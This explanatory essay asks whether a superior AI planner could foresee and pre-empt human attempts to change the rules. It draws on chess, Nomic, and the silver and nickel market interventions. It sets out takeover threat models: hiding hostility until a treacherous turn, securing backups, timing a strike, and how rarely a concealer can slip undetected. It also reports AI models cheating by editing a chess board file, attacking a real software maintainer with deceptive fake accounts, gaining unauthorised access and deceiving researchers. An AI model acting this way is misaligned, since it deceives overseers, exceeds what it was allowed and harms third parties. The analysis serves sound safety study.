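# Could a superior AI planner anticipate and pre-empt human attempts to change the rules?

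## The chess analogy, the reply to it and the counter-reply

Some researchers who study AI risk expect people to lose a conflict with a hostile AI that plans better than they do, and often compare it to playing chess against a modern engine, which no human can now expect to beat. Doubters answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas in the world people can cut the power, rewrite the law or do something that no plan allowed for. The pessimists respond that a capable AI would expect such moves and make sure they came too late. Much of the dispute depends on how well any planner, human or artificial, can foresee what its opponents will do.

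In this dispute, a *misaligned AI* is an AI system whose aims conflict with those of the people who built or use it. Researchers also use the word in other senses, the nearest of which in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) is called "takeover avoidance". In that sense, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Such a system need not be malicious. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, gives the example of an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. For that system, MIRI explains, a person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

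A *superior planner* is an agent that predicts and plans better than any human or human organisation across most domains. Most writers use the stronger term "superintelligence", which MIRI (2024) defines as AI that can substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities (economic, scientific and military). A superior planner does not necessarily have money, factories or weapons.

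### Certain defeat by unknown moves

The chess analogy answers the natural demand that, if an AI could defeat humanity, someone should be able to say how. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. So anyone weaker than the program cannot predict all its moves. But that person can still be confident about how the game will end, because they know the program picks moves that tend to win. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind much greater than his own.

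A thought experiment in the same entry shows that the two kinds of knowledge are separate. In it, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue could make in each position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecasts for the next move are identical for the two programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you missed something and your position is worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue plays one, you conclude that it has probably blundered.

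Elo ratings give a rough measure of how lopsided games between top humans and engines have become. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of his time, is rated about 2,850, and a 2021 version of the engine Stockfish is estimated at about 3,550. At a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would expect fewer than two points from a hundred games, though the formula is crude for gaps this wide.

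The analogy requires the engine to beat humans over a whole game, but not to judge every position correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human sees at once that it is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Even with blind spots like this one, an engine still beats every human over a whole game.

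The argument does need a domain with room for surprising moves. In noughts and crosses, a competent child already knows the best play, so no intelligence can do better than draw. Arbital notes that the reasoning may fail in any domain that is simple and closed enough, and AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* likewise restricts it to cases with a large and complex space of strategies. Both would count the real world as complex enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI goes further, arguing that a smarter adversary is far harder to outmanoeuvre in life than in chess because life offers it many more options.

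### The reply: humans can leave the board

The doubters also start from the openness of the world, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Chess is a *closed game*, in which both players know all the possible moves in advance and neither can add to them. A player losing to Stockfish cannot win by unplugging the computer. An *open-ended conflict* has no agreed list of moves, and people can make *rule-changing moves*, which alter what the other side can do or fall outside its understanding of the contest.

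Switching the machine off is the most familiar example of changing the rules. Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", but had little faith in it. Russell quotes him in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and thinks switching the machine off may be the most common response he hears from AI researchers. Strong AI systems now run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported.

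The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman developed the reply more fully in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They grant that an AI far better than all present-day humans across many fields will one day exist and, for the sake of argument, that it may be able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they argue that a human plays chess alone, whereas humans in a real conflict "can and will use all the tools at their disposal", and that many of those tools will themselves be AI.

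The essay rests on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term goals, since others can judge the result on its own merits. Steering a company for a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. A system with only short-term goals can still be powerful and active. Barak and Edelman include systems that drive cars and execute trades. They argue that a takeover would require that only AIs with long-term goals be powerful in several key domains. Otherwise, the misaligned AI would have to defeat the people of its own time, who could have equally powerful help from AIs with only short-term goals.

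Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. In the first firm, the AI simulates the effects of a decision and explains its advice in terms the humans can check, for instance that selling at a loss will raise market share. In the second, the AI follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, and the board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that the second firm would have much advantage, partly because they think large social systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon even to a superior analyst. They also expect short-term AI to strengthen the defence directly, by helping people write software with mathematical proofs of its security and by monitoring other AI systems.

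Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess fits their argument less well. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since the arrival of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, and Barak and Edelman presume that the human would now add nothing to the team. If real-world strategy goes the same way, humans with AI tools will do no better than the tools alone, and the result will depend on whose side the tools are on. Jakub Kraus takes up that question in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kraus points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist before a full superintelligence does, and that these might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and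 Soares answer that people would not know how to keep such agents loyal, and that the agents could collude with one another instead. Kraus thinks their loyalty might be easier to secure than that, and might not have to be perfect.

### The counter-reply in five premises

The pessimists' main answer to the switch-off reply is that it wrongly assumes the AI will do nothing to prevent being switched off. Russell (2019), in the New York Times, compared saying "we can always just switch them off" to planning to beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. He argued that the machine will anticipate how people might interfere and act first to prevent it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a short version of the same argument: a human has thought of shutting the AI off, and the AI is by assumption smarter than any human, so it will think of this too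 and prepare.

This account of what the preparation might look like comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the sixth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists four phases of a takeover. In the first, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work and its abilities grow rapidly. The last two phases bear on rule-changing moves. During *covert preparation*, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if it needs to, escapes from human control. During *overt implementation*, it carries out the plan openly because it no longer has any reason to hide, and it may begin by removing the people who could oppose it. Bostrom's book calls the switch from good behaviour to hostility a "treacherous turn".

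Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story. Their fictional AI, Sable, gets past its safeguards, secretly copies itself, runs the copy where nobody monitors it, gathers the means to act and only then overwhelms humanity. In Kraus's retelling, intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers.

Reduced to its steps, the counter-reply says of a misaligned AI that is also a superior planner:

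1. The AI knows that humans can change the rules.
2. It can hide its hostility.
3. It can secure enough backups and resources to survive what humans do to it.
4. It can choose a moment to act when human responses come too late.
5. It can foresee those responses well enough for steps 2 to 4 to work.

If all five hold, attempts to change the rules will not protect anyone, because the AI will have blocked them or made them useless in advance. The pessimists mean this kind of *pre-emption* when they say that unplugging the machine is not a solution.

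The middle three premises have been stated explicitly in print. MIRI says that lying low and acting nice until a chance comes is such an obvious strategy that even fairly unintelligent humans can manage it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, according to a review in The Spectator, that a superintelligence could back itself up everywhere so that nobody could switch it off. MIRI adds that the AI could prepare many routes to takeover at once and would need only one to succeed. On timing, the MIRI briefing predicts that a superintelligence will make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same danger as few detectable signs beforehand and a rise to power too fast for meaningful preparation. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes a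 slower variant, in which the AI's advantage is patience on timescales that human planners hardly consider.

Premise 5 gets much less separate attention. In Russell's version, the machine anticipates "all the ways" in which a human might interfere, and the word "all" makes this a much stronger claim than premise 1. An AI could be certain that people will try to interfere and still be wrong about how or when.

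The counter-reply assumes that the AI is hostile, and none of the five premises explains why it would be. MIRI itself divides the danger into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to disempower humanity and that it would be able to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, likewise separates the claim that a superintelligence could bring the Earth's resources under its control from the claim that intelligence does not determine goals. Someone could therefore accept all five premises but believe that nobody will ever build a hostile AI, or expect a hostile AI but think that it would lose.

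### Foresight and power

Premises 1 and 5 are about foresight, or what the AI knows about human responses. Premise 3 is about power, which includes copies, computers, money and any other resources the AI can use. Premises 2 and 4 require both. To hide its hostility, an AI has to predict what its overseers will look for and control its own behaviour well enough not to show it. To strike at the right moment, it has to estimate how fast people will react and have the means to finish before they do.

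Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over, and the list shows how much his case depends on power. Strategising is one; the others, in Grace's summary, are improving its own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Whether greater intelligence would bring proportionally greater power is disputed. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humanity to a man facing a mouse, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, asks what follows if an elephant facing a mouse is the better comparison.

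AIs with enough power could also win without better foresight. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of only human ability could win if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The army could win without predicting where the cavalry would charge. MIRI imagines, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, though it concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor. Where the gap in power is that wide, premise 5 hardly matters, because almost any human response would fail whether or not the AI anticipated it. The premise matters most for an AI that plans better than people but still depends on their electricity, their hardware and their failure to notice what it is doing.

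## What a rule-changing move is

Game theory gives a way to separate the different things people mean by "changing the rules." Game theorists describe a game by listing its players, the actions open to each player at every point, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoff each receives for every way the game can end. In the standard treatment, all the players know this description and know that the others know it too. Chess fits the description exactly, since both players see the whole board, the actions are the legal moves, and the payoffs are a win, a draw or a loss.

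An *overlooked move* is an action that was available all along but that the opponent's model of the contest left out. Switching off a chess computer is an overlooked move because the program's model contains only the board. A *restructuring move* changes which later actions are possible or what they achieve. Passing an emergency law and cutting a network connection are both restructuring moves. An *invented move* is one that nobody had thought of, including the person who eventually makes it.

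These categories overlap because "overlooked" and "invented" describe what people know, while "restructuring" describes what a move does. Pulling the plug on the chess computer is both overlooked and restructuring. The distinction still matters because a rule change can defeat a planner either by surprising it or by being too strong to resist, in which case anticipating the change may not help.

Restructuring moves are also harder to distinguish from ordinary ones than they seem. Capturing a queen changes what is possible later, since the opponent loses every move the queen could have made. The capture is still ordinary because it doesn't change the rules that determine which moves are legal in a given position. A diagram of every way a game could go doesn't show this difference, because a capture and a rule change both appear as branches leading to different futures.

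### A game in which amendment is legal

The philosopher Peter Suber invented the game Nomic in 1982, in which changing the rules is a normal part of every turn. He explains in *A Game of Self-Amendment* that he wanted to illustrate the legal claim that a constitution's amendment clause can authorise its own amendment. Play starts from 29 rules. On each turn a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then throws a die and adds the result to their score. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Sixteen of the rules start out as "immutable", but players can vote unanimously to make one mutable and then amend it. They can also repeal the rule that players must obey the rules, a possibility Suber discusses in the commentary printed with the rules in *Nomic*.

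An amendment in Nomic is a restructuring move, and every player knows that amendments are coming. Players still surprise one another, because they know that an opponent will propose some rule but not which one. The list of possible moves is complete only in the sense that it includes every rule anyone could write down.

One of the starting rules makes planning ahead even harder. If the players cannot settle whether a move is legal, the first player unable to complete a turn wins. A cunning player can therefore propose something that looks innocent, get it passed, and win through the contradiction it creates. Suber, who wrote the rules, calls the variety of such paradoxes "truly impossible to anticipate".

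Foresight is also of limited use to a player without votes. For the first two rounds, a rule change needs everyone's agreement, so any one player can block it. After that, a simple majority is enough, unless the players have amended the voting rule by then. If the others gang up on a player, she may know exactly what they are about to do and still lose. What she has already won has some protection, since another immutable rule bans retroactive changes and she can veto any attempt to make that rule mutable.

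### Silver, 1979–80

Commodity exchanges change rules in much the same way, but with real money at stake. An exchange runs a market and writes its rules, and it can change those rules while traders hold positions that depend on them.

In the summer of 1979, members of the Hunt family, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, began adding to an already large holding of silver. By the end of the year, they and related firms had more than 195 million ounces, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was about 15% of the estimated world stock. The price of silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August to a peak of more than $50 on 17 January 1980.

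About half of the Hunts' position was in futures, contracts to buy silver at a set price on a later date. A buyer of futures puts down only a deposit, called margin, and has to add cash whenever the price falls. At the end of December, a $30,000 deposit could control more than $170,000 worth of silver. The Hunts had also borrowed against the bullion they owned outright. Their plan therefore depended on a high price, willing lenders and rules that the exchanges could change.

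COMEX, one of the two main American silver exchanges, changed its rules. It began raising margins in the autumn of 1979. On 7 January 1980 it adopted Silver Rule 7, which limited contracts rather than raising margins, according to the chronology in *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*. On 21 January it restricted trading to liquidation, so traders could close positions but not open new ones. It acted at the urging of regulators, according to the ABA Journal's *A Tale of Two Silver Markets* (2019), and the new rules in effect required the Hunts to sell.

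The price fell from about $44 to about $34 by the end of January, held roughly steady until early March, and then collapsed to $10.80 on 27 March. By then the Hunts had told their brokers they could not pay. In The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt blames the exchanges, arguing that high margins shut out small buyers while position limits forced large holders to sell, which left him "a seller without buyers". He had an obvious interest in that explanation. The final collapse also began seven weeks after the liquidation rule, so the January rules may not have been the whole cause.

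The Hunts had warnings. A COMEX committee questioned Herbert Hunt on 6 November, two months before the first limit, so he knew the exchange was watching. But the authorities' behaviour that autumn suggested a mild response. In October, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, worried that the Hunts owned perhaps half of the silver traded on the main exchanges. ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009) recounts that the commissioners were divided and did nothing. The exchanges' first margin increases barely slowed the family's buying. Anyone extrapolating from this would have expected more pressure, but probably not a ban on new positions.

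After tightening its rules, COMEX later loosened them. On 25 March Bache, a brokerage that had lent heavily to the Hunts and faced ruin if they defaulted, asked for lower margin requirements. COMEX cut them by a third the next day, which freed about $80 million for Bache. The SEC staff objected that exchanges could manipulate margins in this way to benefit particular traders. The episode suggests that a forecaster would learn more by asking whom the rule-makers want to protect than by studying how they have behaved so far.

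### Nickel, 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) acted much faster than COMEX, and its decision applied to trades already made. Nickel for delivery in three months closed at $28,919 a tonne on Friday 4 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and at about $48,000 on the Monday. Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had bet that the price would fall. As the price rose, such firms had to buy nickel contracts to limit their losses, which pushed the price even higher. It peaked at $101,365 just after six on Tuesday morning. The exchange suspended trading at 8.15, and at 12.05 it announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight.

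The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court's judgment in the lawsuits that followed, *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (2023). The hedge fund Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million.

The decision to cancel belonged solely to the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain. He woke at about 5.30 and had concluded by 5.50 that the market was disorderly. At 7.24 a colleague circulated an estimate that the exchange's members would have to find another $19.75 billion in margin by nine o'clock, and that at least five of them would default. At a 52-minute meeting, executives discussed whether to let the trades stand, adjust their prices or cancel them. The head of the clearing house, which guarantees every trade, described the danger of letting them stand as a "death spiral",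 in evidence quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024). If members defaulted, the clearing house would have to buy nickel to close their positions, which would raise the price and cause more defaults. The LME announced the cancellation a little over six hours after Chamberlain first judged the market disorderly.

The exchange cancelled the trades under an existing power, and in law the traders should have known that it could. Its rulebook allowed it to cancel any trade where it considered this appropriate, and legislation required it to have such a power for exceptional cases. The High Court held that Elliott and Jane Street, as experienced firms with their own lawyers, must have understood the rules they had agreed to, and could have traded nickel elsewhere. Elliott appealed and lost, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the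 case, as the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* page records.

But a firm can agree to a rule without expecting the exchange to use it. The same judges admitted that it is sometimes a legal fiction to presume that people understand their contracts. After losing in the High Court, Elliott complained of "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). One of the appeal judges described the price movement as "a once in a generation event" (Mining Weekly, *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*). Traders had little history from which to estimate how often the exchange would cancel a whole morning's trades.

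The events of that morning would have been even harder to predict. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, fined the exchange £9.2 million and describes a night full of accidents. At 4.49 the operations team in Hong Kong switched off the price bands, the exchange's automatic limits on sudden price changes, because the team thought its main job was to let genuine trades through. It did not alert the senior managers in London, who were off duty, and nobody was reading the mailboxes that received the routine notifications. A board member learned what was happening from an app on his phone. When Chamberlain cancelled the trades, he knew neither what had caused the spike nor that the price bands were off. A trader trying to predict his decision would have had to account for how little the exchange's managers knew about what their own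 staff had done.

The outcome was easier to predict than the steps that led to it. An exchange whose clearing house guarantees every trade has a strong reason to stop a price rise that would bankrupt its members, whatever caused the rise. Someone who reasoned this way could have expected some kind of intervention without knowing anything about Hong Kong.

The nickel case also casts doubt on the counter-reply's premise that an AI could act when human responses come too late. Elliott agreed its trades between 4.23 and 8.07, before the exchange stopped anything, and the exchange undid them anyway. Acting first does not secure gains that exist only as entries in somebody else's records, such as bank balances, company shares and rented computers, at least while the people who keep the records can still act. But changing a record cannot undo physical damage, such as a wrecked power station.

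### The larger game

The pessimists have a good objection to all of this, which is that every rule change is an ordinary move in a larger game. If we add the exchange to the nickel market as another player and give it the action "cancel the trades", the cancellation no longer changes any rules. The law firm Linklaters describes the appeal judgment in similar terms in *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, explaining that Elliott's rights were subject from the start to the exchange's power to cancel. The same step works for chess if we add the person sitting next to the computer and the action "pull the plug".

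This step is possible even when players are uncertain about the rules. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse players who are unsure which game they are in. The theorist lists the possible games and assumes that one is picked at random at the start, with each player seeing only part of the result. A trader who thought there was a 10% chance that the LME would cancel trades would multiply the expected profit by 0.9. On this view, the losers in both markets planned for a game that left out possible rule changes, and a superior planner would not make that mistake.

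The objection defeats the simplest version of the doubters' reply, in which skill at planning stops mattering as soon as humans act outside the rules of the game. A planner can prepare for someone pulling its plug if its model includes the person and the plug. But part of the objection's strength comes from hindsight. After the event, we can always redefine the game so that whatever happened was a move in it. A planner has to define the game beforehand, with the right players, the actions open to them and some idea of how likely they are to take each one. Harsanyi's method assigns probabilities to games that somebody has already described. It does not help with possibilities missing from every description, which are the subject of formal models of unawareness.

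There is also no obvious place to stop enlarging the game. The LME's rulebook is subject to legislation, which a parliament can change. Ultimately, only the laws of physics are fixed, and nobody can plan by listing everything they permit. Planners therefore have to group the possibilities into categories, such as "the exchange intervenes". Often this is good enough. A trader who expected some intervention could have made smaller bets without knowing what form it would take. But sometimes the right preparation depends on the details. A spare generator helps an AI if people cut the electricity, but not if they stop believing what the AI tells them.

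Even a complete model would not have saved Elliott's profits. If its traders had been certain that the LME would cancel, they could have traded less, or somewhere else, but they could not have made the LME's trades stand, because the decision was Chamberlain's and he did not consult them. The Nomic player facing a hostile majority has the same problem. Every rule change belongs to a larger game, but we still have to ask how complete the planner's model of that game is, and who controls the body that makes the rules. An AI might gain that control by influencing officials, or by force, as coup plotters try to do. Until then, foresight would mostly help it decide which plans to avoid.

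The two exchanges probably make human rule-making look easier than it would be in a conflict with an AI. Each had undisputed authority over its own market and could enforce its decision because it controlled the records. If a misaligned AI were running on computers in many countries, no single official could cancel what it had done. But the AI would have to deal with many rule-makers instead of one, including governments, electricity companies, banks and the owners of the computers, and any of them might act without waiting for the rest.

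### AIs that leave the board

AIs can change the rules too, and some have already done so at chess. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues. The researchers told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and won by cheating in about 6%. In those wins, it overwrote the file that recorded where the pieces stood to give itself a crushing position, and Stockfish then resigned.

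DeepSeek's R1 also tried to cheat without prompting. Two models of an older type, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. In a later version of the study, Bondarenko and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer o3 also cheated often.

Stockfish was by far the better chess player in these games, but it lost some of them because its model covered only the board. This is a small example of what the doubters argue, except that an AI played the human's part. The pessimists can also use the result, because it shows that language models look for moves outside the official game when they expect to lose. An AI that looks for such moves itself is more likely to realise that humans will look for them too.

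The study is much weaker evidence that an AI could foresee what humans would do. The models only had to notice a file they could easily access, and their opponent could not respond to anything outside the board. Even so, most of o1-preview's attempts failed. The models also may not have been defying anyone, since the researchers had asked them to win and had not told them to play fair.

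## Concealing hostile aims until humans cannot respond

People usually change the rules because they think something has gone wrong. The exchanges that restricted the Hunts and cancelled the nickel trades could see the trouble in prices. According to the second premise of the counter-reply, a misaligned AI would give people no such signal, because it would hide its hostility until they could no longer stop it.

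Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. While an AI is weak, he argues, people can shut it down or retrain it, so an AI with aims they would reject does best by behaving as they want. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason to behave. An AI can learn to deceive in this way without being taught, as long as it understands that people are watching it and how they would respond to behavior they disliked.

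### What good behaviour can prove

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying your starting odds by this ratio gives your updated odds.

Suppose you think a new system has a one in ten chance of being misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 9. The system then passes a safety test that any aligned system would pass. If a misaligned system would be just as certain to pass, because it behaves well whenever people might be watching, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, even after ten thousand such tests.

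This argument covers only evidence that both kinds of system would produce equally often, so there are two ways around it. One is to look at evidence other than behaviour, such as a model's internal computations. The AI company Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its researchers also examined these computations and concluded that the model was aware its actions were transgressive while it took them. They could not have learned this from the actions alone. But recognising that a model knows it is breaking a rule is easier than finding a long-term aim that it has never acted on.

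The other way around the argument is to hope that the misaligned system makes mistakes.

### How rarely a concealer can afford to slip

If a system slips with probability *s* on each task, the chance of at least one slip in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. A system that slips on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 99.3% chance of slipping at least once in 5,000. To have a 99% chance of completing those 5,000 tasks without a slip, it could slip no more than about once in 500,000.

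AI companies keep far more than 5,000 records. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs that the models had reached the internet without permission (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). To have an even chance of leaving no slip in that many transcripts, a system would have to slip in no more than about one in 700 million.

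A clean record is strong evidence that a system is not clumsily concealing hostile aims. A system that slips on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 0.7% chance of a clean record over 5,000, so a clean record would cut a 10% suspicion that a system is of this kind to less than 0.1%. But nobody knows how often a misaligned system would slip. If half of the 10% suspicion is about systems that never slip, a clean record lowers the suspicion only to about 5%, and no amount of further testing of the same kind will lower it much more.

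The calculation also treats every task as a separate chance to slip, which is probably wrong. Copies of a model are identical, so they tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations, and 5,000 similar tasks may amount to only a few real chances. Many tasks offer no chance to slip, because an AI that plans to turn hostile in five years can fix bugs honestly until then. It risks exposure mostly when it prepares for that, for example by acquiring money or copying itself. Premise 2 is therefore easiest to satisfy for an AI that makes no preparations, but premise 3 requires many.

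### From a slip to a response

A slip protects people only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts on it. If each of these happens half the time, only one slip in eight leads to a response. The system that slips once in 1,000 tasks then has about a 46% chance of provoking a response within 5,000 tasks, compared with 99.3% if every slip led to one. More tasks raise the chance, but only if each slip gives people a fresh opportunity to respond. If they misread the first slip because of a mistaken assumption, they will probably misread later ones too.

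An incident in July 2026 went through all of these stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times to measure how well several models could solve it. According to AISI, in 10 of the runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

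In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying it had not previously seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. AISI knows of no resulting harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

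Another incident went unnoticed for much longer, about seven months, even though the model made no special effort to hide it. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a third party's system during a cybersecurity test. The test's builders had told the model it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts that summer and found three similar incidents, but missed the transcripts containing this one. Staff found it in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The search of 481 million transcripts followed. Its first pass flagged 9.2 million, and its second found nothing else as serious.

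The July incident took longer to understand than to contain. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in early August, AISI's researchers did not yet know when the model had realised that its actions were real. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters in the test. If it believed this, the incident was more a misunderstanding than a deception.

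Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. They took the model's summary of its work when it was about to submit the malicious code, and added hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it carry on, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with 16 additions. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

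The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the assigned task. Their evidence for the motive is indirect, since it depends partly on what the models wrote about themselves, but it suggests that Mythos 5 was not pursuing a hidden plan of its own.

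This kind of self-justification still makes slips harder to understand. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident inside Anthropic, also involving Mythos 5, in which the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm because the model justified its actions in its reasoning. An overseer who reads a plausible excuse may see the misbehaviour but let it pass.

People can notice deception and act on it before anyone outside is harmed, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company had expected the model to be a major improvement and had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the company's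 safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope it had permission for and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds, citing a Wall Street Journal report, that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

### Striking on suspicion

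The argument so far has assumed that people respond only to evidence, but states sometimes attack without it. The political science paper *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how this happens between two states. A challenger can secretly build up its forces, and a defender, which is stronger for now, can attack before the build-up is complete.

The game has two rounds and goes as follows.

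1. The challenger decides whether to build up, at a cost *k*.
2. If it does, the defender gets proof of this with probability *p*. If it does not, no proof ever appears.
3. The defender either attacks or offers the challenger a share of whatever they are disputing.
4. If the challenger has built up and the defender has not attacked, the challenger is stronger in the second round and can demand a larger share. The extra share is worth *g* to the challenger, and the defender loses the same amount.

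The defender loses *c* by attacking. If *g* is smaller than *k*, a build-up isn't worthwhile. If *g* is smaller than *c*, an attack isn't worthwhile, and the defender puts up with whatever the challenger does. The interesting cases have *g* larger than both.

Open preparation then fails, because a defender that is sure to see a build-up would attack every time. The challenger therefore does not try, and both sides stay at peace. Peace also holds when detection is imperfect, as long as the challenger's chance of escaping notice is too small to make a build-up worthwhile, which means that (1 − *p*)*g* is no larger than *k*.

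When detection is worse than that, the challenger is tempted to build up in secret and present the defender with a *fait accompli* that it is too late to reverse. But neither side can follow a fixed policy. If the challenger always built up, the defender would always attack and the build-up would be wasted, but if it never did, the defender would never attack and a secret build-up would pay. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. Debs and Monteiro show in the online appendix that the challenger builds up with probability *c*/(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*g*). A defender who sees no proof keeps the peace with probability *k*/((1 − *p*)*g*), and otherwise attacks on suspicion alone.

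Suppose that, as shares of what is in dispute, the build-up would gain the challenger 40%, preparing costs it 10% and an attack costs the defender 20%. The formulas then give these results:

| Chance of detecting a build-up | Challenger builds up | Defender attacks if it sees no proof | Overall chance of an attack | Attacks that hit a challenger that was not building up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
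| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 75% or more | Never | Never | 0% | None |

In the first row, the challenger's concealment is perfect, but the defender still attacks three times out of four because it knows what the challenger could gain by preparing in secret. Half of these attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the danger with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which its leaders justified by weapons programmes that turned out not to be active. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against opponents who are not arming.

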